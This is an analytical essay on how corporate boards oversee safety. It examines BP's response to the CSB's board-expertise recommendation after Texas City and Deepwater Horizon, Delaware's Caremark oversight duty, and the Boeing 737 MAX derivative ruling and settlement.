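BP deserves some credit for counting losses of primary containment, a measure of process safety that covers unplanned releases from pipes, tanks and other equipment. But the count fell by 22 percent in 2010, the year of the Macondo blowout. The blowout presumably added only one to the total, the same as a modest leak at a refinery. The Baker Panel's process incident index had a similar weakness. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the American Petroleum Institute made it mandatory to weight incidents by severity in the third edition of its standard, in April 2021.

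So the directors were better informed in 2010 than in 2005, but mostly about leaks that had already happened. A director with drilling experience would probably have asked how many kicks there had been and how quickly crews had responded, both of which the CSB later suggested as indicators. The CSB argued that without such a director, the SEEAC depended on BP's employees to point out the gaps in their own reports.

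### Did expertise fail, or was it in the wrong place?

A sceptic could say that BP had followed much of the advice it got after Texas City and had another disaster anyway. A stronger committee, a genuine expert and process safety indicators didn't prevent the blowout. On this view, accidents come from decisions that crews and engineers make under pressure, and a board is too far from those decisions for its members' backgrounds to matter much.

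The other reading is that the expertise never reached drilling, where the danger was. Wilson worked on refineries, no independent director had the background that R11 described, and the SEEAC had nobody from drilling. If so, Deepwater Horizon tested BP's substitute for R11 rather than R11 itself.

The second reading fits the facts better. But it suggests that BP's refineries should have done well after 2007, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hayward reported in his letter that major incidents in refining and marketing had fallen by 90 percent since 2005. BP gave no counts, as the CSB complained. Even a fall from ten incidents to one would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time if incidents were independent, so the improvement may have been real. However, BP was measuring from the year of the Texas City explosion, and almost any later year would look good by comparison.

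When the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspected Texas City again in 2009, two years after Wilson started, it cited 439 "willful" violations. It was concerned, among other things, that BP had still not identified which alarms in each unit were critical to process safety, four years after an accident in which a high-level alarm had failed to sound. In August 2010 BP agreed to pay $50.6 million for failing to correct hazards, then the largest penalty in OSHA's history. The CSB concluded that "little changed" in how BP managed the refinery. That may be too harsh, but hiring an expert adviser to watch the refinery had clearly not been enough to get its repairs done on time.

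It is also doubtful that following R11 to the letter would have prevented the blowout. A director from refining, as R11 recommended, would have known that a board needs to hear about the condition of safeguards, but might not have known which safeguards matter on a deepwater well. The CSB seemed to recognize this in 2016, when it asked, without answering, whether a director with experience of both process safety and offshore drilling could have improved the board's oversight at Macondo.

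That suggestion is hard to follow because BP also ran pipelines and petrochemical plants, and a board of a dozen people cannot include a specialist in every kind of fatal accident the company might have. BP could reasonably have chosen a refining expert in 2007 and still lacked drilling expertise on its board in 2010. A director who knows process safety in general, with specialist advisers for each business, may be the best compromise for a company like BP.

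The CSB compared BP with Pike River Coal, a New Zealand company whose only mine exploded in November 2010. None of its six directors had experience of underground coal mining, though the chairman had worked in metal mining. Coal mines release methane, which can explode, and the directors accepted management's assurance that the gas was mostly a nuisance. This seems to support having directors with expertise in the particular technology, but the board also had weaknesses that it could have fixed without mining experience. It had not seen an insurer's survey that warned of a methane explosion, and its safety committee had not met for 13 months.

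Much the same is true of pay at BP. A former vice-president for drilling described "incredible pressure" to cut costs in 2008 and 2009. The vice-president at the time of the blowout had several cost targets in his performance contract but no process safety goals. The CSB argued that directors without industry knowledge could not see what was wrong with such contracts. This isn't very convincing, because the Baker Panel had told the board to link executives' incentives to process safety targets, and any director who had read the panel's principles could have asked whether BP was doing so. The CSB also did not show that the directors ever saw the contracts.

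Transocean is a useful comparison because drilling was its whole business. Its board based 20 percent of the 2009 bonus on safety and 70 percent on financial results. The safety part depended on injuries, the potential severity of incidents and dropped objects, with no separate measure of process safety. It would have been natural for the board to reconsider this formula after a year in which the Deepwater Horizon sank and 11 people died.

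Instead, the company awarded bonuses for its best year ever in safety, and its chief executive had to apologize after a public outcry. People who knew drilling well had made the same mistake with injury rates as BP's refining executives had before Texas City. This counts against appointing a director for industry experience alone.

### BP's later changes and the closing of R11

BP's biggest change after the blowout was in management. In September 2010 it set up a safety and operational risk division with the power to intervene in technical work anywhere in the company. According to Process Engineering's *New BP boss moves to tackle disaster-prone performance* (2010), the division placed experts inside the operating businesses, including exploration projects and refineries, to check that they followed common standards. Directors could now ask the division for an independent view of a well.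 The new chief executive, Bob Dudley, also began reviewing how BP's pay schemes rewarded safety.

The CSB published its criticism of BP's board on 17 April 2016, and on 25 May it closed R11 as an "Acceptable Alternative Action". The criticism was about the board in April 2010 and the closure was about what BP had done by 2016, so the two decisions don't contradict each other.

The CSB closed R11 after concluding that BP appeared to have met the recommendation's intent. It gave three reasons: the SEEAC and senior management regularly monitored process safety using leading and lagging indicators, the board had added several directors with backgrounds relevant to overseeing process safety in refining and BP's other businesses, and an independent refinery expert was advising the committee.

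The CSB did not name the directors. Bowman was very likely one of them, and Anderson may have been another. In its annual report, BP (2018) listed both as members of the safety committee in March 2018, with Alan Boeckmann as chair. If Bowman was one of the directors the CSB meant, part of BP's alternative to R11 came only after Deepwater Horizon.

The closure is weak evidence that the alternative worked. The CSB based it on measures that BP had submitted, and the agency's two-page summary does not mention Deepwater Horizon or compare accident rates before and after. The closure does show that the CSB accepted a combination of directors, advisers and indicators instead of one specified appointment.

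The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had already closed the two companion recommendations, R13 on indicators in January 2013 and R12 on incident reporting in November 2015. The indicators that the CSB listed in 2025 as BP's response included releases, fires, spills and overdue inspections. These had all appeared in the Maroon Book for 2009, though overdue inspections appeared there without a figure.

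### How the idea entered industry guidance

While BP was working out its alternative, British industry was moving closer to what the CSB had asked for. In December 2005, nine months after Texas City, a gasoline tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and the resulting vapor cloud exploded, injuring 43 people. Investigators blamed poor leadership as well as failed equipment, according to Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Begins In the Board Room*. The depot's tank-filling systems were deficient even though independent auditors had examined them, and the operation lacked clear board-level leadership on process safety.

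After Buncefield, regulators, companies and trade unions in Britain agreed on a set of principles through the Process Safety Leadership Group. Under PSLG (2009), "at least one board member should be fully conversant in process safety management". A later version from the pipeline operators' association, UKOPA (2025), changes "should" to "shall" and gives the director the job of advising the board on how well the company is managing process safety risks and explaining what the board's decisions would mean for process safety.

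The second job is more interesting because both Texas City and Macondo involved cost targets passed down from above as well as information that failed to travel up. A director who could tell colleagues what a 25 percent cut would do to a refinery's maintenance might have been more useful than one who could interpret last year's leaks.

The British principle is looser than R11 in two ways. It does not require professional experience of a particular technology, so a director could meet it through training. It also does not require the director to be a non-executive. A company could satisfy it with its own head of operations, who would know the subject but would be reporting to the board on his or her own work. On the other hand, the principle applies to a range of hazardous industries and does not depend on guessing which part of a company will have the next accident.

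In June 2012 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy countries, published *Corporate Governance for Process Safety*. The CSB summarized it as calling for senior leaders to be actively involved in process safety, on the grounds that this reduces downtime, makes equipment last longer and lowers insurance costs. The CSB noted that such guidance is sometimes unclear about whether "senior leaders" includes non-executive directors. This matters because non-executives depend on management's reports.

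The offshore industry followed later. Hynds describes principles that the trade association Oil and Gas UK published in 2019, which resemble the 2009 ones and also cover competence at board level. All this guidance shows that the idea of a safety-literate board had become respectable, but it is not evidence that such boards have fewer accidents. Testing that would require research comparing many companies.

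### The lawsuits against BP

The shareholder suits over Macondo that the CSB described were about what BP had told investors. In one, still pending in 2016, the retirement association of Alameda County, California, and other investors alleged that BP had misled them about its commitment to putting safety first and that they had lost millions of dollars as a result. Investors brought a similar suit against Transocean over its statements about blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency.

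The investors sued for their own losses, not on the companies' behalf as in a derivative suit. They had bought shares at what they said was an inflated price, and their claims depended on whether the companies' statements were misleading. A court could decide such a case either way without ruling on whether BP's directors had made a proper effort to oversee drilling. The CSB thought that BP and Transocean had probably complied with US disclosure rules, which required very little specific information about process safety.

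## The Delaware ruling on Boeing's board, 2021

The investors who sued BP and Transocean complained about what those companies had told the market, but Boeing's shareholders alleged in a derivative suit that the directors had never seriously tried to oversee the safety of the company's airplanes. On 7 September 2021 Zurn, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, let most of the claim against the directors go ahead. She applied a duty that Delaware's judges had developed over the previous 25 years and that demands less of directors than many people would expect.

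### A duty to have a reporting system

In 1963, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to run "a corporate system of espionage" to catch employees breaking the law. Read broadly, the ruling left directors better off knowing very little.

Allen (1996) rejected that reading in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark, a health care company, had pleaded guilty to mail fraud after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Its shareholders alleged that the directors had failed to supervise the employees responsible. In deciding whether to approve a settlement, Allen wrote that directors must assure themselves that the company has a reporting system reasonably designed to give management and the board timely, accurate information about legal compliance and business performance. He left the system's level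 of detail to the directors and accepted that even a good system would sometimes miss things.

Ten years later, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this Caremark duty in a case about a banking company. According to *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a note by the law firm Morris James, the court set out two ways directors can become liable. They may have "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or they may have set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring a red flag. These are called the no-system claim and the red-flag claim below.

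Neither is easy to win. Allen called the theory "possibly the most difficult" one in corporation law for a plaintiff. Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, upheld the dismissal of the suit against all fifteen of the banking company's present and former directors. The court recognized that good-faith oversight will not always stop employees from committing crimes, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* (2006) explained. If there were no red flags, a judge looks at what the directors did to put a reporting system in place, not at whether the system worked.

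### Why carelessness is not enough

Both claims require bad faith, which here means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Delaware lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large companies have such an exculpation clause, and Caremark's directors relied on theirs. After *Stone*, a director who fails to act in good faith breaches the duty of loyalty, as Gibson Dunn (2006) noted. Shareholders therefore usually have to show bad faith to recover anything from the directors.

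Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code also protects directors who rely on officers and experts. *Good Faith* (McLaughlin, 2006) lists good faith as a condition of both this protection and exculpation. A director who asks the chief engineer whether a design is safe and gets a plausible but wrong answer should be protected. Section 141(e) is much less useful to a director who never asks, because that director has no answer to rely on.

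None of this law requires a director to be an expert. Allen quoted an older opinion by Judge Learned Hand about a Mr. Andrews, a director who was "not very suited by experience for the job he had undertaken". Hand refused to hold him liable for that, since "Directors are not specialists like lawyers or doctors," and the shareholders had chosen him. Allen agreed that the legal question was whether a director had made a good-faith effort to be informed and to exercise judgment. A board of only bankers can meet that standard at a company that makes explosives, though choosing such a board might be unwise.

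### Listeria and "mission critical" safety

For many years the Caremark duty had little practical effect because judges almost always dismissed the claims early. The important change came in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), a case about an ice cream company.

Blue Bell Creameries was one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States. From 2009, regulators repeatedly found dirty conditions in its plants, including condensation dripping into empty ice cream cartons. The company had five positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2013 and ten in 2014. According to the complaint, managers knew this but the board did not. Sanitation appears only once in the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings, when an executive reported that an outside audit "went well". In 2015 three people died, and Blue Bell recalled everything it made.

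The lower court dismissed the shareholder's claim, reasoning that Blue Bell had safety controls and that the real complaint was that they had not worked, which the Caremark duty does not cover. Strine, writing for the Supreme Court, disagreed because the controls belonged to management. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule that managers must report on it. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company with a single product, and directors had to make a good-faith effort, or in Strine's word "try", to monitor it at board level.

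Lawyers for companies differed somewhat on how much had changed. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) interpreted the ruling as finding bad faith in the directors' failure to take specific steps on food safety. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) emphasized the unusual facts and said that such claims remained very hard to win. Both seem right. The court had told directors where to focus, but a board could meet its demands by setting up a committee and scheduling regular meetings.

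Strine did not fault Blue Bell's board for lacking a food scientist. Paul Kruse, the chairman from 2014, was also the chief executive and had been responsible for the plants for years, so at least one director knew a great deal about making ice cream. The other directors needed a routine to bring them the test results.

### How one sensor could push an airplane's nose down

The shareholders' account of the MAX begins in 2010, when Airbus announced a fuel-efficient competitor to the 737. Designing a new airplane could have taken Boeing a decade, so Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737, which would take six years. The engines had to sit differently on the wings, which tended to tilt the nose too far up in flight. When aerodynamic fixes failed, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

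Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only if the airplane had both a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a high G-force. In 2016 Boeing changed the software to work at low speeds too, and a high angle of attack alone became enough to activate it. MCAS read that angle from a single sensor outside the airplane, where a bird, lightning or freezing weather could make it fail. Between 2004 and 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received more than 216 incident reports involving failures of such sensors.

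A false reading could therefore make MCAS push down the nose of an airplane that was flying normally, and do so repeatedly as the pilots tried to pull it back up. The usual protection is redundancy, such as requiring two sensors to agree. Suppose a sensor reads falsely high on one flight in 100,000. Software that relies on one sensor will misfire that often, but software that requires two to agree will misfire only once in 10 billion flights if the sensors fail independently. The real gain would be smaller, since ice can affect both sensors at once, but still very large.

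Boeing found in an internal analysis that an MCAS failure could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to recognize it and respond. It assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, which made a serious accident look nearly impossible. But pilots would have had trouble responding that quickly, because their manuals did not really describe MCAS. Boeing wanted the FAA to treat the MAX as so similar to the older 737 that pilots could train on a tablet instead of in a simulator. An alert meant to warn them of a faulty sensor did not work on at least 80 percent of the airplanes Boeing delivered, including the two that crashed.

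A director who understood flight controls would probably have objected to MCAS relying on a single sensor. Some of Boeing's engineers did object, and in 2013 they proposed a way to detect false readings. Managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In late 2015 another engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Boeing had plenty of people who understood the danger, but their concerns never reached anyone on the board who might have overruled the managers.

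### What reached the directors before the first crash

At the hearing in June 2021, the defendants' lawyer, Joshua Rabinovitz, told Zurn that he did not think anything in the record suggested that the board had heard about MCAS before the first crash. His statement is some of the best evidence in the case because it came from the directors' own side.

The board's five committees dealt with audit, finance, compensation, special programs, and governance and nominations. From the development of the MAX until regulators grounded it, the audit committee never mentioned "safety" in connection with the airplane, according to the complaint. John Briggs, a director who retired in 2011, said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. The shareholders pointed out that Southwest, Delta and four other airlines had safety committees or similar controls at board level. Board-level safety oversight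 was therefore familiar in aviation, although the comparison is imperfect because airlines operate airplanes rather than design them.

Boeing's Safety Review Board was an internal body of managers and engineers, not a committee of directors. Mid-level managers such as the chief pilot and the chief project engineer handled the concerns it received, and it had no way of reporting to the directors. In the summer of 2018, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX wrote that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". He was worried mainly about production pressure, not MCAS, and no such complaint reached the directors.

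The directors had their most direct chance to ask about the design in August 2011, when they approved the MAX. Three people at the meeting said no director asked how larger engines would affect safety. The directors asked about the choice of engine, staffing, delays and penalties in customer contracts. They then gave the chief executive, James McNerney, full authority over the airplane's final specifications and production, and did not require him to come back to them.

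MCAS did not yet exist at the time of this meeting, so even the best question about the engines would not have uncovered its reliance on a single sensor. An aeronautical engineer might have asked how the new engines would affect handling and been told that Boeing was studying it. The delegation was probably the more serious mistake, because the board had not planned a time to hear what the study found.

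Management did brief the directors on a workplace safety program called "Go for Zero", with statistics on injuries to Boeing's employees. These figures measured the danger of working in Boeing's factories, not the danger of flying in its airplanes, just as BP's injury rates had not measured the danger of an explosion. On 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the board that he had added safety metrics to his monthly report, but these too concerned workplace safety: lost workdays, recordable injuries and near misses.

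### Between the crashes

The first MAX to crash hit the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, minutes after takeoff, after MCAS repeatedly forced its nose down. The table covers the board's conduct from then until the second crash.

| Date | Event | What the directors received or did |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air Flight 610 crashes, killing 189 people | Nothing from management for a week |
| 5–7 November | Boeing warns airlines about false sensor readings without naming MCAS; the FAA issues an emergency directive | Half-page email from Muilenburg saying Boeing believes the MAX fleet is safe |
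| 12–13 November | *The Wall Street Journal* reports that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS | Director Arthur Collins forwards a news summary; Muilenburg tells the board the report is "categorically false" |
| 23 November | First board call after the crash | Attendance optional; no minutes |
| 16–17 December | Regular board meeting | Five minutes on eight topics, including MAX deliveries; five on a legal memo that covered the crash |
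| 24–25 February 2019 | Regular board meeting | Board postpones any investigation of its own |
| 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes, killing 157 people | Emails from Muilenburg on 11 and 12 March; board call on 13 March, after the FAA grounds the MAX |

Soon after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the existing fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years on average. Boeing's own assessment was consistent with this. At a constant rate, that implies about an 11 to 17 percent chance of another fatal crash within 132 days, the time between the two crashes. As far as the documents show, management did not give the directors the FAA's estimate. They would not have needed engineering training to understand it. Edward Liddy, a director and retired insurance executive who had run Allstate, would have understood it very well.

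The directors may have learned more about MCAS than the rest of the story suggests. Management's talking points for the optional call on 23 November explained MCAS and a planned software update, which they called a "further safety enhancement", and denied that Boeing had deliberately withheld information. There are no minutes, so people who weren't on the call can't be sure how much of this Muilenburg and his colleagues said. But if management followed the talking points, the directors who dialed in knew by late November that a bad sensor reading could trigger software that pushed the nose down, and they could have asked how likely that was to happen again.

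### Why the no-system claim survived

Zurn compared Boeing with Blue Bell, the ice cream company, and found the two sets of allegations "remarkably similar". She said Strine's list of failings was not a checklist, because boards have wide discretion over how they organize oversight. But airplane safety was as central to Boeing as food safety was to Blue Bell, and in her view Boeing's board had left it to management in much the same way.

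The directors answered that the audit committee oversaw risk in general and had dealt with questions about battery fires on an earlier airplane, the 787 Dreamliner. Zurn considered these isolated occasions and found no sign that anyone had made the committee responsible for airplane safety. The directors also said that the board had visited factories, heard safety described as an "enduring value" and followed the FAA's certification of the MAX. Zurn replied that the board had followed certification to learn when it could sell the airplane, not whether customers would be safe in it. As in *Marchand*, meeting a regulator's requirements did not show that a company's directors were overseeing safety.

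At the hearing, Rabinovitz argued that management's practice of raising important safety issues with the board was itself a kind of protocol. Zurn asked whether this protocol operated only when management chose to raise something. Rabinovitz agreed, and could not point to anything in writing. This was a serious weakness in the defense, because a board that hears only what management chooses to tell it has no independent way of knowing what it has missed.

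Muilenburg's messages after the Lion Air crash illustrated the problem. He sent them on his own initiative, and they mostly defended the airplane and blamed the airline's crew and maintenance. Zurn treated the warnings that reached management but not the board, such as the employees' complaints and the ten-second analysis, as further evidence that the board had no reporting system.

The remaining question was bad faith. Zurn thought she could infer it from the lack of any system, as Strine had done, but she also saw direct evidence of it. On 15 March 2019, Collins wrote to David Calhoun, the lead director, proposing that the board devote a whole meeting to quality. In a follow-up message, Collins recalled that every board meeting at Medtronic, a medical device maker where both men had been directors, had begun with product quality and safety. Zurn took this to show that directors knew what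 Boeing's board should have been doing. She drew the same conclusion from Calhoun's later interviews, in which he claimed, falsely according to the complaint, that the board had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and considered grounding the MAX.

### Why the red-flag claim survived too

A red-flag claim normally assumes that a company has a reporting system and that the system delivered a warning, so it is somewhat at odds with an allegation that there was no system. Zurn did not need to resolve this because, she reasoned, even if the directors did have a system, they had ignored the red flag that followed.

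The Lion Air crash was a warning that the board could not have missed, even without internal reports. By mid-November the directors knew that a major newspaper was blaming MCAS, a system that Boeing had not explained to pilots. Zurn found no evidence that any director questioned management's denial or asked for more written information about MCAS, the sensor or the FAA's approval. In February the board formally decided to delay its own investigation until the regulators had finished theirs, or until it thought one was appropriate.

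This part of the ruling has the least to do with expertise. A director could follow it with only the technical knowledge the newspaper had given its readers. Boeing's chief executive and the *Journal* gave conflicting accounts, and the board could have hired an independent engineer to find out which was right.

This is also where the directors might have done best at trial. They had assurances from a chief executive who knew the airplane well, and section 141(e) protects good-faith reliance on officers. Zurn did not discuss that provision. The shareholders would have had to show that the directors' trust in Muilenburg was a conscious failure to do their job, not just poor judgment.

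### What Zurn dismissed and what she left unproved

Zurn dismissed the shareholders' claim that the board had bought Muilenburg's silence by letting him retire with unvested stock awards worth about $38.6 million instead of firing him for cause. She found no specific facts to support the claim, and she thought a board could reasonably decide that a public fight with its former chief executive would harm the company more than letting him retire with the awards.

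Zurn also dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, including the chief engineer, although the officers knew far more than the directors did. She did so on procedural grounds, because the shareholders had not explained why the directors could not decide fairly whether to sue the officers. She did not decide whether officers themselves owe a Caremark duty.

The surviving claims were still allegations, and Zurn had to draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favor. Flat statements in her opinion, such as "The Board publicly lied", can therefore mislead readers, because they rest on the complaint and not on cross-examined testimony. The shareholders could now collect more evidence, but the case later settled, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

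The allegations were nevertheless better documented than most. Before suing, the shareholders had used their legal right to inspect certain company documents, through a books-and-records demand, and obtained more than 44,100 documents totaling over 630,000 pages. Zurn considered it reasonable to infer that any evidence helpful to the directors that was missing from these documents did not exist. Some documents were heavily redacted, though, and the legal memo that the board discussed in December 2018 was redacted entirely.

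In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas attributed shareholders' growing success in such cases to these demands. They listed four other oversight suits that had avoided early dismissal in 2019 and 2020, all with facts they considered egregious. But the claims remained difficult. In June 2021, ten weeks before the Boeing ruling, the Court of Chancery dismissed a red-flag claim against FedEx's directors because they had not ignored the warnings they received.

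### What the opinion says about the directors' backgrounds

People sometimes cite the ruling as a criticism of boards that lack technical experts, and one sentence in it seems to support them. Zurn wrote that many seats on Boeing's board had gone to "political insiders or executives with financial expertise". Her two examples were Kenneth Duberstein, a lobbyist who had been a director since 1997, and Calhoun, a private equity executive. She also wrote that McNerney had no technical background.

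These remarks all appear in the opinion's account of the facts, not in the legal analysis, where Zurn discussed committees, agendas, reports and what the directors knew. The lack of a reporting system would have supported the same no-system claim even if every director had been an aeronautical engineer, and a board of lobbyists with a working safety committee and regular reports would probably have had that claim dismissed early.

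Directors' experience does enter the analysis once, as evidence against them. Collins and Calhoun had seen at Medtronic how a board can put product safety first, and Zurn used this as evidence that they knew Boeing's board was falling short. Because bad faith depends on knowledge, experienced directors do take on more legal risk than ignorant ones, to some extent. But this is a poor reason to turn down a board seat, since an experienced director can remove most of the risk by asking for regular safety reports and keeping a record of the requests.

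At least three of Boeing's directors had technical experience, but none was quite the expert the company needed. Muilenburg, an aerospace engineer who had joined Boeing in 1985, understood airplanes, but he was also the executive whose work the other directors were supposed to check. Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral who had commanded nuclear submarines, knew about operating dangerous machines but not about designing flight controls. Lawrence Kellner's experience was in running an airline, Continental.

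Muilenburg's case suggests that expertise on a board does not help much if the person who has it also controls the information the board receives. He was chairman and chief executive at the time of both crashes, and he told his fellow directors that the MAX was safe. The defendants did not argue that his knowledge should count as the whole board's.

Giambastiani's behavior changed when the board's structure did. The documents show no sign that he pressed management about airplane safety before the second crash. Eleven days after that crash, he sent Muilenburg an article and highlighted a comment suggesting that the pilots were at fault. In April 2019 the board created a temporary committee on airplane design and safety, with Giambastiani as its chair. He was the only director present at more than half of the committee's eighteen fact-finding sessions. He asked the chief engineer about pilot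 training and the sensor alert, and in June he proposed sending safety reports to the audit committee and the board.

Giambastiani's experience seems to have become useful only once he had a committee, a clear responsibility and access to Boeing's engineers. He is only one director, though, and the crashes would have made anyone focus more on safety. His colleagues' poor attendance also suggests that when a board relies on one expert, the other directors may leave the subject to that person.

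### Criticisms of the ruling

Much of the direct evidence of bad faith comes from after the second crash. Collins wrote his email five days after it and described his thoughts as "lessons learned". He also wrote that he did not believe Boeing had a systemic problem with quality, and that the board had not lost confidence in management. The email sounds more like it came from a director who had just realized that something was missing than from one who had known all along. Allen had warned in 1996 against letting judges second-guess directors after a loss, and a critic could say that Zurn did that.

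Collins and Calhoun had their Medtronic experience long before the crashes, and Boeing's directors also had earlier reasons to think about airplane safety. The FAA had grounded the Dreamliner in 2013 after its battery fires, and in 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of FAA cases about quality and safety. This history is good evidence that the board could have seen the need for a reporting system, but weaker evidence of what each director was thinking. The shareholders had to make their case against a majority of the board, and the Medtronic evidence covers only two directors.

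The red-flag claim has a related problem. It requires that directors knew they were failing in their duty, but Zurn wrote that the board "was aware or should have been aware" that its response fell short. "Should have been aware" describes carelessness, which an exculpation clause would normally excuse. She may have meant only that the facts supported an inference of actual knowledge, which was enough at that stage. Still, the directors could have argued over the looser wording at trial.

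A critic could also object that choosing a cheaper design, which the FAA then certified, was a business decision that turned out terribly rather than a violation of the law. Delaware's judges are much more willing to hold directors responsible for failing to watch for illegal conduct than for failing to foresee a loss. In 2009, for example, the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had not properly monitored the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages.

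This objection is weaker in Boeing's case than it first appears, because the company had broken the law as well as taken a risk. The FAA closely regulates airplane safety, and Boeing's technical pilots had misled it about MCAS. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. But Zurn's reasoning depends mainly on the board's neglect of safety, not on the fraud, and she left unclear how far it would extend to a dangerous but unregulated product.

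A more practical criticism is that the Caremark duty rewards paperwork. Weinstein and colleagues advised boards to give a committee explicit responsibility for critical risks, schedule at least one presentation a year on them, and record the discussion in the minutes. These steps are sensible, but a board could take all of them without making the company's products safer.

BP is a good test of this criticism, although Delaware's rules did not govern its directors. If they had, the board's safety committee and the yearly reports it received before the Texas City explosion would almost certainly have defeated a no-system claim. A red-flag claim would have been harder to dismiss, but BP's management was also telling the directors about its plans to fix the problems. BP's board would probably have passed the legal test that Boeing's appeared to fail, even though the reports it received were too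 general to show which refinery was in danger.

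## Boeing's settlement and its board since 2022

Four weeks after Zurn's ruling of September 2021, Boeing's directors and the shareholders suing them agreed in principle to settle. The deal requires at least three directors to have experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. The shareholders' lawyers negotiated this requirement, which Zurn had not asked for in her opinion, and she approved the settlement in February 2022. Less than two years later, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight.

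### Who paid

The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative Action* (2021) explained that individual shareholders would get none of it because they had sued on the company's behalf. After $18.26 million in lawyers' fees, Boeing kept about $219 million. The directors paid nothing themselves, and the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order and Final Judgment* (2022) records that they deny "any and all allegations of fault".

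The lead plaintiffs were New York State's pension fund and the Fire & Police Pension Association of Colorado (FPPA). FPPA's *Statements on Proposed Settlement of Boeing Lawsuit* (2021) described the settlement as the largest recovery for a Caremark claim in Delaware's courts. But it was only about 1 percent of what the crashes had cost Boeing, which in 2020 put its losses at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion in litigation costs.

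The shareholders' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, explained at the hearing why they had settled for so little after winning an early ruling, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022). He said the insurance came to $550 million and none of the directors most likely to be liable had that much money. He also expected Boeing's board to form a special committee to take over the suit, which would have stalled the case while legal bills used up the insurance.

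Friedlander was also unsure of winning. He thought it would be very difficult to prove that any director had acted in bad faith before the first crash. The stronger claim was that directors should have acted between the two crashes, but the losses from that period were far smaller. Because he was defending the settlement, Friedlander had good reason to understate the claims he was giving up. Still, he was least confident about the years before the first crash, when an expert director might have questioned the design of MCAS.

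Boeing mailed notices to more than 96,000 shareholders, and two objected. One objector, Walter Ryan, wanted the directors to contribute personally. His lawyer suggested about a million dollars from Muilenburg, who, according to the lawyer, had left with $62 million. Zurn understood the wish for contrition but pointed out that no court had found the directors liable. She said a trial might have produced such a finding but could not have changed how Boeing was governed.

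### What Boeing agreed to change

The table combines the terms Zurn listed with details from Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* and the Ombuds Blog (2021), which reproduced the settlement's section on the ombudsperson.

| Subject | What Boeing agreed to |
|---|---|
| Directors' experience | Add one qualified director within a year; keep at least three |
| Safety committee members | Independent directors only, with relevant experience "to the extent possible" |
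| Reports to the safety committee | Regular reports on employees' safety complaints, FAA airworthiness directives and important messages to or from the FAA |
| Reports to the full board | From the chief aerospace safety officer, at least twice a year |
| Chair | A bylaw separating the job from the chief executive's |
| Executive pay | Continue to take safety measures into account |
| Ombudsperson | Start a program within nine months of the court's scheduling order, and keep it for five years |
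| Public reporting | Disclose the safety improvements made since the crashes |

Several of these terms required what Boeing was already doing. It already had a separate chair and considered safety in executives' pay. By Friedlander's count, it also had two qualified directors, so it had to add only one more to meet the expertise requirement.

The requirement is also fairly easy to meet. Boeing's *Corporate Governance Principles* (2025) require the committee that picks nominees to ensure the board has at least three people with a background in aviation or aerospace, engineering "and/or product safety oversight". Because of the "and/or", an electrical engineer from the phone industry or an airline's former finance chief would qualify, though neither would necessarily know how an airplane's flight controls can fail. The CSB had asked BP for one director with experience of both refinery operations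 and process safety, which is narrower and probably more useful.

Boeing had to keep most of the terms for at least four years. After that, the board could drop the three-director rule on its own, because it can amend its governance principles. The rule was still in place in April 2025, before the four years were up.

The most original part of the deal was the ombudsperson. According to the text that the Ombuds Blog reproduced, the job covers only the unit of Boeing employees who check and certify the company's airplanes on the FAA's behalf. Most people who build the airplanes do not belong to that unit. The plaintiffs made the job sound broader. FPPA described a channel for "Boeing employees", and Friedlander told Zurn that it would help bring the concerns of mechanics and other line workers to the board.

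For the people it covers, the program is fairly well designed. The ombudsperson keeps their names confidential on request, meets the board's safety committee without management at least once a year, and can go to the committee at any time if managers are not dealing with a problem. However, the ombudsperson reports to the chief aerospace safety officer, who is part of management, and the committee only has to be consulted on hiring and firing the ombudsperson.

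### The argument over a pilot

Ryan also wanted the board to include a pilot qualified to fly Boeing's newest airplane. His lawyer, Clinton Krislov, argued that people in Boeing's simulators had seen what MCAS could do, but that they had no connection to the directors. He said the crashes would not have happened if a pilot had reported to the board regularly.

Zurn asked why better reporting would not serve the same purpose. The first part of the Caremark duty, she said, does not require that directors "have that technical expertise and knowledge themselves; we look for reporting." This is the clearest statement in the case of what the law requires, and the settlement she was about to approve went further. Krislov largely conceded the point, saying a required report from somebody who had flown the airplane would be enough.

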